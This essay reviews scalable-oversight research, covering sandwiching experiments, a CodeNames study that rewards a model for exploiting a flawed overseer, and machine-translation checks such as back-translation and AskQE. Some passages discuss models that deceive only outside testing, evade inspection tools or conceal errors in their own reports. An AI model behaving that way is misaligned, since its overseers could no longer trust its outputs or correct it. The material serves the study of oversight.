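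A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could explain nearly all of the gain on MMLU. Each question has four options, so a person who knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57 percent, as the unaided participants did. If she instead accepts the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right on 57 percent of those questions, she will score about 76 percent, close to the actual 75. This estimate is generous because it ignores the fact that people and models tend to find the same questions hard. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72 percent, against an actual 77. The difference is probably larger there because participants could check the model's quotations against the story.

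Deferring in this way is sensible, but it isn't oversight. It works only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage has shrunk since 2022. The assistant had 52 billion parameters. Today's leading models answer MMLU questions about as well as experts are estimated to, so their ability on this task no longer falls between that of non-experts and experts.

### Later experiments

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that participants would rarely know the answer to. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one about medicine, two about law, and one about the grammar of Lojban, an invented language they could not read. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

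Participants answered 55 percent of the questions correctly by themselves and 71 percent after talking to a GPT-3.5 model. The model alone answered 75 percent correctly, so participants would have scored higher by copying its answers. These figures combine all four topics, so they don't isolate the effect of not knowing Lojban.

The cases where the model was wrong matter most for oversight. Each of the 192 participants had one such case, and 72 of them (38 percent) answered correctly. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction or worked out the answer by combining the model's statements, so questioning exposed about a fifth of the model's 192 errors. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This helped them when the model was wrong but did not clearly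 help overall.

Recchia and colleagues also tried to turn the participants' questioning into a better model, which is closer to what Cotra had in mind. They gave the model a participant's conversation, told it to question itself in the same way, and tested it on 72 new questions. It normally got 75 percent right. Nobody earned the bonus they had promised for a ten-point improvement, although one participant's conversations brought the model to 84.9 percent. In a second study, people could research a model's long answers online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

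*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) studies the second kind of help on Cotra's list, dividing a judgment among people. It considers tasks that no single expert can do, but where each expert may be able to rule out an answer. Suppose every question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, it will have chosen the ruled-out option a third of the time. So if it chooses the ruled-out option on 5 percent of all questions, it is wrong on about 15 percent of them. Researchers can therefore estimate the model's error rate without knowing any of the correct answers.

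A translation experiment could try the same with people who read only French. They can rule out translations that aren't proper French or that make no sense, but the errors they rule out aren't a random sample. They will never rule out a fluent French sentence that means something different from the English original, so the calculation would underestimate the most dangerous kind of mistake.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to software. A person who can't program asks for a website but can't judge the code, so the system works with them on the requirements document that precedes it. The system divides the document into a tree of topics and has the user choose or rank options under each. Users can also reply that they don't care or don't know, and their replies shape later questions. A judge model then counts how many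 of the requirements the user was supposed to have in mind appear in the finished document.

With GPT-5, the documents covered 67 percent of these requirements, compared with 50 percent after an ordinary conversation and 48 percent when a coding tool wrote the document straight from the initial request. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement over the coding tool was small, from 60 to 62 percent. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a 54 percent improvement with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 36 percent after an ordinary conversation to 55 percent. But Gemini scored 46 percent without any conversation, so much of that gain only made up for what the ordinary conversation had lost.

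Most of the users were simulated by a language model that received the full requirements and played a non-expert. Zhou and colleagues found that its replies agreed with those of human annotators 68 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. They also hired one person as a user, who worked through ten cases. The scores again rose with the number of questions, which is encouraging but limited evidence about human users.

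They also trained the questioning model. Rewarding it for asking questions that the simulated user cared about raised the average score only from 52.7 to 53.6 percent. Adding a reward based on the target requirements raised it to 55.9 percent, but only the first gain meets Cotra's condition, because the second reward uses the answer key in training.

### Outputs that only look right

One reader of Cotra's proposal expected any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback to be useless or harmful. He also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, since outputs that only look good to supervisors would also look good to investors. He exempted sandwiching because the experts find out whether the supervisors have fooled themselves. In the translation example, the English speakers might reward translations that come with confident explanations. Their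 satisfaction would then rise while the bilinguals' scores stayed flat, which would show that the training had not improved the translations.

The same reader thought there was an 80 percent chance that a general solution to the sandwiching problem would require a major conceptual advance. He compared the problem to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knows the law will usually get a better contract, and centuries of practice haven't changed this. Cotra replied that researchers had put little effort into the problem so far, so nobody knew how hard it was. Another participant said the owner could do as well as an expert if she studied law for a year, or perhaps if she delegated parts of the question to a very large team. That is too expensive for one contract, but AI assistants might make it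 cheap. It is an open question whether many small judgments can replace one expert's judgment. Translation is a reasonable place to test this, since checking names and numbers is easy to divide up but judging whether a whole letter sounds rude may not be.

Others worried that the task is too easy. Developers who want good medical advice can train the model on examples of it, and professional translations are even easier to find. Cotra's condition forbids this during the experiment, but it can't undo the model's earlier training. Bowman and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work, since multiple-choice questions with answers are common on the web. A model trained on millions of French sentences paired with English translations may need only a hint that someone wants a good translation. The English speakers would then get credit for a skill the model learned from bilinguals.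 Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing a language with few translations online, but they would then have more trouble finding bilinguals to score the result.

### A model that deceives deliberately

Sandwiching mainly tests whether supervisors can train a model that has no plans of its own. Cotra considers the objection that the most frightening possibility is a model that behaves well in training because it understands that it has to, then causes harm once training is over. She concedes that her projects aren't designed to detect this and calls it a weakness.

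A translator could pass the test and still be dangerous. Suppose it translates faithfully except for one sentence in 100,000, which it alters where the change would matter. Bilinguals who score 1,000 sentences have about a 1 percent chance of seeing an altered one, and no chance if the translator can tell a test from real use and alters nothing during the test.

Cotra answers that other research feasible at a similar scale doesn't tackle the problem directly either. She also thinks serious deception will probably have milder forerunners, which researchers could look for and study if they have experience with such models. In her view, a good part of the risk from AI comes from more ordinary training failures, which sandwiching does address. This is a fair defence of doing the research, but it gives no reason to trust a model because it did well in the experiment.

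Cotra reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, was cautiously favourable towards work of this kind but would put more emphasis on understanding a model's answers and decisions. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, held a broadly similar view. If developers could see why a translator chose a word, they could select models that reach the right answer for the right reason. In the discussion, Cotra raised the concern that a developer who keeps training until the inspection tools show nothing wrong may end up with a model that evades the tools. The reply was that a training process is too simple to get past a good overseer, but a model that already deceives might manage it, so developers should use the tools early enough to avoid creating one.

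Critics also asked researchers to list the conditions that a success in English and French would depend on but that might not hold later. The model may have been too weak to understand its supervisors' psychology in detail, the training may have put little pressure on the supervisors' judgment, and the test texts may have resembled the training texts.

Another approach is to make the model deceptive on purpose. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. A small language model gives a one-word clue, and a program picks the words on the table that are most similar to it. There are six good words and four bad ones, and the clue's true score is the number of good words the program picks before it hits a bad one. During training, another program plays the overseer and estimates this score, sometimes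 with a built-in flaw. The model's reward is

R = R_o + α(R_o − R_r)

where R_o is the flawed overseer's score and R_r is the score from an overseer without flaws. When α is above 0, the model earns extra reward for any difference between the two, so it has a reason to look for clues that only the flawed overseer likes.

In one test, the overseer ignored one of the four bad words. Setting α to 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words but the overseer's score by only about 0.05, so the overseer would hardly have noticed. In a second setup, the model had to name the words it was hinting at. The researchers then needed a larger flaw and an α of 0.75 to lower the true score by about 0.3.

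A translation experiment could copy this by rewarding a translator for errors that the English speakers miss and the bilinguals catch. The bilinguals would take part in training only to create an opponent for the supervisors, not to help them. If the English speakers still got good translations, their method would look much stronger. But the test can only expose weaknesses that the opponent can find. In the CodeNames experiment, a plain search through many possible clues exploited the overseer more than the language model did at a similar strength of search.

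### Missing information and missing ability

One reader of Cotra's proposal noted that an easy way to obtain less able supervisors is to deny people who could do the task the time or facts they need. The five-minute limit on QuALITY is an example. The reader doubted that this captures the whole problem, because the supervisors of a superhuman system may lack the necessary concepts and might not acquire them even after years of study.

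Not knowing French lies in between, but closer to the easier case. An English speaker judging a French medical leaflet lacks many facts about French words and grammar, but she has the concepts she needs. If someone truthfully explains that the French sentence tells patients to take the tablets before meals, she understands it fully and can see whether it matches the English. A superhuman drug design might have no such explanation, or only one that takes longer than a lifetime to follow.

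Some parts of translation do require an ability, such as hearing whether a phrase sounds condescending to a French reader. She can't look this up in a dictionary, and if a helper told her, she would have to take it on trust. She could learn to hear the difference herself, but only through long exposure to French. An experiment on the tone of letters or the quality of literary translation would therefore model superhuman work better than one on medical leaflets, although the bilinguals would disagree more about the right answers.

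Even the missing facts are easy to supply only from a reliable source. A dictionary gives the English speaker information from people who know French and have no stake in the result. If her only source is a model, she has to judge whether its answers are true, which is the problem the experiment was supposed to solve. The participants in the Lojban experiment were in this position. A good grammar book would have settled many of their questions, but they had only a model that was wrong a quarter of the time, and they were less accurate than the model.

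In the software experiment by Zhou and colleagues, information moves in the other direction. The user knows what she wants but hasn't put it into words, and the system draws it out by offering choices. Similarly, an English speaker may not have decided whether her letter should be formal. A translator that asks her will do better work, and she needs no French to answer. But the question doesn't help her find out whether the translator did as she asked. Zhou and colleagues accept that their method covers the requirements and not the code.

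### When a result carries over

These differences suggest that researchers need more than a good score to draw conclusions from any sandwiching experiment. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* proposes that they also explain how their method makes up for the supervisor's weakness, and argue that the same mechanism will work in the task they ultimately care about.

The CodeNames experiment illustrates this because the researchers knew each overseer's flaw exactly. An overseer that overlooks good words no longer has to search for them when the model names its targets. For an overseer that overlooks bad words, a second model points out one that the clue might bring to mind, and the overseer only has to decide whether the objection is correct. Neither arrangement helps an overseer that misjudges how similar two words are, because it still has to make that judgment.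 The researchers compare this with overseeing a model that drafts legislation. AI assistants could read the whole draft and predict its effects, but a person would still judge whether those effects meet the stated goals, and the result would depend on how often that person is wrong.

In the translation example, the condition distinguishes between aids that might produce equally good scores. A dictionary makes up for what the English speaker doesn't know because bilinguals compiled it, and there is no equivalent for a subject that no human understands. Cross-examining the translator depends on the model contradicting itself when it is wrong. That could work in other subjects, but it fails if the model makes the same mistake every time or lies consistently. Dividing the work helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, which has to be shown again for each new task.

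Cotra is more optimistic about what happens when models overtake the experts. If the aids contain none of the experts' knowledge, and work in several subjects and for people of different ability, she sees no particular reason for them to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Once nobody can score the result, she suggests giving the same aids to experts and to laypeople and comparing the models they train. If the results depend mostly on the aids and not on who uses them, the two models should behave alike. Researchers could already try this with bilinguals and English speakers. Agreement between the two models would be weaker evidence than a bilingual's score, because an aid that misled both groups in the same way would also make the models agree.

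## Physicians deciding on translations they cannot read

Many clinicians already do at work what supervisors do in sandwiching. An emergency physician discharging a patient who reads only Chinese may paste the written instructions into Google Translate and then have to decide whether to hand over the result. For *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings*, Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022) interviewed 20 physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives about situations like this.

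A year later, *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) studied the decision in an experiment with 65 English-speaking physicians who knew no Chinese. It compared two aids. One was quality estimation (QE), an automatic prediction of how good a translation is, made without a reference translation. The other was a back-translation check, in which the physician compares the original with the Chinese translated back into English.

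### The experiment

The researchers chose 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions, favouring complicated sentences and words with several meanings, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation conveyed the meaning of the English and how much it could harm a patient. They found 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated the clinical risk of nine as moderate or worse. The risk is lower in ordinary use. An earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite found a risk of significant harm in 8 percent of Google's Chinese sentences and 2 percent of its Spanish ones.

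Each physician first judged all 28 translations without help. For each one, she said whether she would give it to a patient who reads only Chinese and rated her confidence from 1 to 5. She then judged the same translations again with one of the aids. Thirty-five physicians saw a back-translation, also by Google Translate, and 30 saw a QE rating. The instructions were to ignore the risk of lawsuits and to assume they had already gone over the text with the patient through an interpreter.

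The QE model scores each translation between −1 and 1. Physicians would find such a score hard to interpret, so the researchers replaced it with one of three messages: the translation was consistent with the source, retained most of its meaning, or preserved only some of it and missed significant parts. They set the cut-offs at 0.101 and 0.072, using 125 other sentences labelled by a bilingual physician. Using these labels would count as a leak under Cotra's rules for sandwiching, because someone who reads Chinese helped to build the aid.

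The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy:

CWA = (1/S) Σ ± c/5

S is the number of sentences and c is the physician's confidence. The sign is plus for a correct decision and minus for a wrong one, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. With QE, the average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 (apparently in percent), a statistically significant gain. With back-translation, the average rose from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups saw every sentence twice and only the QE group improved significantly, so the second look alone doesn't explain the gain. But 19.6 is still low, since a physician who was always fully confident and right 60 percent of the time would score 20.

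### The dangerous translations

Back-translation did much better on the translations that could hurt someone. The table shows the percentage of physicians who correctly withheld six of the nine riskiest translations.

| Subject of the instruction | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94 | 53 |
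| Knee drained by surgeons | High | 91 | 37 |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80 | 23 |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71 | 43 |

The QE ratings probably account for much of the difference. Of the nine risky translations, the QE model gave two the best rating, five the middle one and two the worst. The life-threatening translation got the worst rating, and most physicians withheld it. Both of the high-risk translations got the middle rating. A physician who reads that a translation retains most of the meaning doesn't know whether the missing part is a dose or a turn of phrase. With a back-translation, she can at least see what changed, and she is well qualified to judge whether it matters.

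Catching these errors didn't raise the overall score because the back-translation group did worse on sound translations. One survey sentence said the patient was in hospital "because you had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed". The back-translation read "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." A careful physician might withhold the Chinese translation because of this, although the clumsiness may come entirely from the translation back into English. Withholding all 28 translations would have caught every harmful one, so some of the high detection rates may reflect general suspicion.

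Which aid is better therefore depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. CWA penalizes withholding a good translation as much as handing over a dangerous one, but few hospitals would consider the two equally bad. Physicians had more confidence in QE, even though it let more dangerous translations through. When asked afterwards how confident they would be using their aid in clinical work, the QE group averaged 2.6 out of 5 and the back-translation group 1.6.

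### Confidence without better translations

Two years earlier, *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) had found almost the opposite effect on confidence. In its experiment, 52 English speakers were asked to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, for example to send a special request to a hotel. They wrote in English, watched the translation appear, and could reword the English until they were satisfied. Depending on the trial, they saw a back-translation, red highlighting of words that a QE model flagged as risky, suggested paraphrases, some combination of these, or none of them. Native speakers rated the translations from 2,486 completed trials.

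People's confidence was 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale with back-translation, but the translations were hardly better, and the effect on quality was not statistically significant. Overall quality averaged 4.24 out of 5 with back-translation alone, 4.17 with paraphrases alone and 4.13 with highlighting alone. Rewording the English sometimes helped. One participant's "I teach my son English" came out in Czech as teaching him "Englishman", and changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. Rewording could also introduce errors. When someone changed an ID that "has expired" to one that was "out of date", the Czech described it as obsolete.

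Participants' confidence was only weakly correlated with translation quality (0.14 across all trials), which is more worrying for oversight. Speed seems to have mattered too. One Czech system was a faster, slightly less accurate copy of another. Participants were about as confident in the faster one (3.73 against 3.70), although native speakers rated its translations lower (4.19 against 4.33).

The two experiments are more consistent than they first appear. The hotel requests were short and mostly translated well, so their back-translations were usually reassuring. Mehandru and colleagues chose sentences likely to be mistranslated, so their back-translations often looked alarming. In both experiments, people responded to how the English back-translation read. Whether this served them well depended on how closely it reflected the quality of the translation, which they couldn't read.

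Many people have no way to check a translation. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum. The visitors read a Spanish message with an English translation and picked the photograph it described. Those who knew no Spanish failed to notice any type of translation error, including clumsy English that other English speakers had recognised as clumsy. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such people often rely on a translation they don't assume is right, because they don't know how else to decide.

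### Asking questions of both texts

AskQE is a method that builds on the back-translation check, and the table of questions that helped English speakers judge Spanish guidance is one way of presenting its results. Ki and colleagues first have a language model list the separate facts in an English sentence, and a classifier discards any that the sentence doesn't support. A model then writes roughly three questions from the remaining facts and answers each from both the original and the back-translation. In an invented example, an instruction to take a tablet for seven days becomes seventeen days in the back-translation, so the question "For how many days?" gets two different answers.

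A program can turn the answers into a score by averaging their similarity over the N questions:

AskQE = (1/N) Σ similarity(answer from original, answer from back-translation)

Ki and colleagues tried this on biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. The score fell as errors became more serious, but only from 0.736 for translations with no real error to 0.688 for those with critical ones. They also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation according to the score. These decisions agreed with the professionals' marks 75.75 percent of the time, more often than decisions based on any of the QE methods they compared.

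That figure is weak evidence that AskQE finds bad translations, because most of the translations in the simulation were evidently acceptable. The same test included a crude rule that rejects a translation only if more than five answers differ. With an average of 3.4 questions per translation, this rule must approve nearly everything, and it still agreed with the professionals 74 percent of the time.

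The experiment with human participants is better evidence. Ki and colleagues had each person make a first judgment unaided, then gave them one of four aids: back-translations, question tables, highlights on suspect words in the Spanish, or a language model's explanation of the translation's quality in a few sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions and the share of all decisions that people changed from right to wrong after seeing the aid.

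| Aid | Sound translations | Faulty translations | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 50.9 | n/a |
| Highlighted words | 75.3 | 54.6 | 10.0 |
| Model's explanation | 70.9 | 68.1 | 13.3 |
| Back-translation | 80.5 | 62.2 | 7.2 |
| Question table | 84.8 | 68.7 | 7.8 |

Highlighting helped least, since it marked words that participants couldn't read. The explanations exposed faulty translations about as well as the question tables did, but they also led participants to reverse more correct approvals (31 of 131, compared with 16 of 139 for the question tables). Participants still rated the explanations as helpful as the back-translations and question tables. One wrote "Gave me the answers" and added that they didn't know Spanish.

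Back-translation could mislead people too. Before seeing it, participants in that group correctly flagged faulty translations 91 times, but they approved 16 of these after seeing it. They also corrected 37 of their 89 wrong approvals. With only 18 people in each group, the overall difference between back-translations and question tables was not statistically significant.

The conditions also favoured back-translation. A language model had planted the errors and Google Translate did the back-translation, so the errors and the check came from different systems. In the physicians' experiment, Google Translate did both the translation and the back-translation.

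### How the check fails

Ki and colleagues designed AskQE on the assumption that a good back-translator is unlikely to hide errors and will at worst add new ones, which would make the check too cautious. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) tested a similar assumption on farm machinery manuals, which manufacturers deliver in up to 26 languages, seldom with a qualified reviewer for each. The study planted 5,332 errors, such as a wrong number, a missing "not" or a "must" weakened to "should", in translations into 24 languages. EuroLLM, a small open model, then translated the altered texts back into English.

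Before any special training, the planted errors stayed visible in 87 percent of the back-translations, not counting deleted conditions, which the automatic scoring couldn't measure reliably. Oksanen then trained the model on the same manufacturer's other manuals, as a company might well do to improve it. The usual automatic scores for translation quality went up, but the share of errors that stayed visible dropped to 67 percent. The drop was largest for weakened obligations, from 94 to 30 percent. In one Estonian manual, the altered text said that used oil "should" be collected, but the trained model's back-translation restored the original "must". In a blind comparison of back-translations of weakened obligations, Oksanen could see the planted error in nine out of nine before training and in none out of nine after it.

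The model had learned the usual wording of such manuals. In 40 percent of the training pairs with an obligation such as "must" in the English, a faithful back-translation wouldn't contain one, often because the other language used an imperative. So training rewarded the model for writing "must" regardless of the text it was translating. It hid more errors in passages resembling its training text, but it also hid 37 to 49 percent of weakened obligations in new passages, compared with only 3 percent for the untrained model. The assumption behind AskQE therefore looks reasonable for a general translator and these planted errors, but wrong for a specialised translator.

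Even a general translator can hide many of its own errors when it translates a text back. *Simple Patient Care Instructions Translate Best* (2018) put 100 patient instructions through Google Translate into Spanish and back. Bilingual raters considered nine of the Spanish versions unsafe, and in six cases poor Spanish came back as acceptable English. The numbers are small and the system dates from 2016, but a physician reading only the English would have missed most of the danger.

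A return step can hide an error by repairing it, as with the used oil, or because it has the same flaw as the first step. Oksanen recalls an example from early research on round trips. If a translator renders "tit for tat" word for word, the result is nonsense to the foreign reader, but a return step that also works word for word restores the original English idiom. The mistranslation of "qapla" survives back-translation training in the same way, since each step reverses the other's mistake.

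The reader can share the blind spot, particularly if it is another model. Oksanen had a judge model called Clef compare the back-translations with the originals. Clef mostly treated "must" and "should" as equivalent, so it detected almost no harm from the extra training. A manufacturer relying on Clef would have seen better translation scores and no warning of the harm.

The return step can also add errors, as may have happened with the "vein injection". With the untrained model, Oksanen's automatic comparison raised an alert on 24 percent of the unaltered translations. Some of these translations may have contained real discrepancies, but each false alert takes up a reviewer's time, and a reviewer who sees enough of them may start to ignore alerts.

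These problems matter less for comparing whole translation systems. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of how well round-trip translation preserves meaning, can't rule out that two errors cancel, but it cites recent evidence that round-trip scores agree strongly with human preferences. Earlier work reviewed by Oksanen found that these scores matched human ratings well for entire systems but poorly for single sentences, which are what a physician treating a patient needs to know about.

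### What hidden errors do to the result

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the return step. Suppose a hospital translates 100 instructions and 10 of the translations are harmful. The return step hides the error in 3 of them. A physician notices 80 percent of the errors that remain visible, so she catches 5.6 on average and approves 4.4. In general, if the return step hides a share h of the harmful translations and the reader notices a share d of the rest, the check catches

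(1 − h) × d

which here is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent. Reading more carefully helps only up to a point, because even a perfect reader would catch just 7 of the 10.

Suppose also that the physician wrongly withholds 9 of the 90 sound translations because the return step garbled them. The table compares this case with two others. In one, the return step hides no errors. In the other, the two steps share most of their errors, and the return step hides 8.

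| Harmful translations hidden by the return step | Caught | Approved by mistake | Share of approved translations that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.4% |
| 3 of 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.2% |
| 8 of 10 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 9.4% |

Without any check, 10 percent of the translations handed out would be harmful. The check roughly halves this share when the return step hides 3 errors, but barely reduces it when the return step hides 8. The physician can't tell these cases apart by looking at the back-translations, because more of them match the originals when the two steps share more errors, and the same thing would happen if the translator had improved.

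Suppose a second return translator also hides 3 of the 10 errors, and the physician reads both back-translations. If the two systems fail independently, both hide a given error 9 percent of the time, so on average 9.1 of the 10 errors are visible in at least one version. If she notices 80 percent of these, she catches about 7.3, compared with 5.6 with one back-translation. If the second system hides the same 3 errors as the first, she still catches 5.6 and has twice as much to read.

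The share of translations that are harmful before the check also matters. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translators found errors that could affect patients' care in 7 percent of AI-translated sections in Spanish and 52 percent in Chinese. A check that catches 56 percent of harmful translations would still miss harmful errors in about 23 of every 100 Chinese sections.

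### How alike the systems' errors are

The favourable calculation for two return translators assumed that different systems fail on different texts. Research suggests that language models often fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

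Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a Writer model that gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no connection between the two models. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because good models agree a lot anyway. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, even if their errors are unrelated. The measure takes the form

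similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

so 0 means that two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. Their version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Similarity rose with capability. Goel and colleagues also found that judge models give higher marks to models that resemble them.

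All of this work used exam-style questions and similar tasks, so it doesn't measure how often two translators share an error. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) provides some direct evidence from translation. It compared back-translation with a simpler automatic score for finding major errors in English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Each method could send a fifth of the translations for review. Back-translation caught 139 major errors and the simpler score caught 147, with 128 caught by both. Together they found 158 of roughly 207, compared with about 187 if their successes had been independent. Errors that were hard for one automatic check to find were apparently often hard for the other.

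### Overseeing through an intermediary

A back-translation check is a small case of a common plan for scalable oversight, in which a person relies on one AI system to describe what another has done. For example, a manager who can't read code might ask a model to describe a program in plain English. Suppose the program deletes all records, but a comment in it reads "delete expired records". If the model bases its description on the comment, or on what such programs usually do, the description will match what she asked for. The model will have repaired the error in its description, just as the trained translator repaired "should", and she won't be able to detect it from the description, however good her judgment is.

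The plan therefore depends on the intermediary's errors being independent of the errors it is supposed to reveal. Fluency or accuracy on ordinary work can't establish this, since Oksanen's trained model scored better on the usual measures while hiding more. The danger is presumably greatest when the same model does the work and reports on it, because it has the same gaps in its knowledge both times, and any motive to conceal something would remain when it reports.

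Human translators can make the back-translation more independent. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* used professional translators who had no part in the first translation and who put each foreign sentence back into English without seeing the original. A developer can likewise easily withhold the original request from the model that describes the output. That model then can't simply repeat the request, but it can still guess it, as Oksanen's model did without seeing the English version.

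Training an intermediary to report differences works better than training it to produce the expected text. Oksanen trained a second copy of EuroLLM to read the English and the translation side by side and describe any discrepancy. Training raised the share of planted errors it detected from 19 to 91 percent, so two systems built from the same base model can differ greatly in what they miss. But the checker learned to detect mainly the kinds of changes it was trained on. It missed every change from a torque in newton metres (Nm) to a force in newtons (N), while a simple comparison of numbers and units caught them all. On real Finnish translations, 19 of the 20 alerts that Oksanen examined were false.

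Planting errors is also the most direct way to measure an intermediary. An overseer who knows what is wrong with a text can count how often the report shows it, and can estimate h this way before relying on the check. In translation, this takes someone who reads the language or a model that can introduce the errors reliably. Oksanen used models for most of the word-level errors and still had to check samples, since removing a "not" sometimes produced a sentence that no translator would write. For work that no human understands, nobody could confirm that a planted error was an error. People could also plant only the kinds of errors they already know about, and an intermediary that reveals all of those could still share the other system's unfamiliar mistakes.

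## Human parity in translation: how the choice of raters changed the result

The physicians couldn't read the Chinese. Bilingual raters can compare a translation with the original, and researchers usually treat their judgments as ground truth. In March 2018, bilingual raters scored Microsoft's machine translations of Chinese news as highly as a professional's. By August, two other teams had found that the result depended on who the raters were, how much of each article they saw, and which language the articles were originally written in.

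### Microsoft's claim

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, drew samples from 2,001 news sentences from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition on shared texts. The official English version contained errors, so they had translators write a new one from scratch. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation at a time and used a slider to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded raters who failed to give lower scores to deliberately damaged translations.

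Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine and human translations. In the main result, with at least 1,827 ratings per system, the best machine averaged 69.0, the human translation 68.5, and Google's public service 54.1. They didn't claim that their system was free of errors or that the result would hold for other languages and subjects. They released all their ratings, which let others check the claim.

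An experiment can meet this definition just by being too small or too noisy to detect a difference. On each of three further samples of sentences, the human translation scored higher than all of Microsoft's systems, though the difference was never statistically significant. The main result also pooled three rounds in which nearly the same 15 people rated the same sentences. This repetition shows that the raters are consistent, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make.

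### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same human translation and Microsoft's best machine translation to professional translators with at least three years' experience. The translators chose the better of the two unlabelled versions or called a tie. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese source, and others judged only which version was better English. The table gives the percentage of judgments.

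| | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| English, single sentences | 32 | 17 | 51 |
| English, whole articles | 22 | 29 | 50 |

Professional translators found no significant difference in accuracy when they rated single sentences, and even leaned slightly towards the machine. When they saw whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version. In one six-sentence article, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that the name keeps changing.

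The judgments of the English text surprised Läubli and colleagues, who had expected fluency to be the machine's strength. They suggest that the raters who could see the Chinese text, most of them native Chinese speakers, may have liked the machine's more literal translations.

### Professional raters and original Chinese

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that half of the test sentences weren't originallyChinese. The competition's organisers had English news translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating it back. Translated text tends to be simpler, and in samples of equal length the original Chinese had a 13 percent higher ratio of different words to total words than the translated Chinese.

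Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 Chinese sentences. They read the sentences in order and could see the neighbouring sentences in Chinese. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that infers the strength of each competitor, here the three sources of translations, from its wins and losses.

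| | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The professionals saw a wider gap than the researchers did. They also agreed with each other more, though agreement was not high in either group (0.254 for the professionals and 0.130 for the researchers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

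Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's ratings and found that the crowd workers' scores significantly favoured the human translation when only the originally Chinese sentences were counted. So the crowd workers had detected some of the difference, but including the back-translated half of the test set had obscured it. The language-technology researchers also tended to favour the human translation, and a larger number of them might well have reached the professionals' conclusion. The 2018 case alone therefore doesn't show that less skilled raters get the ranking wrong no matter how many of them there are.

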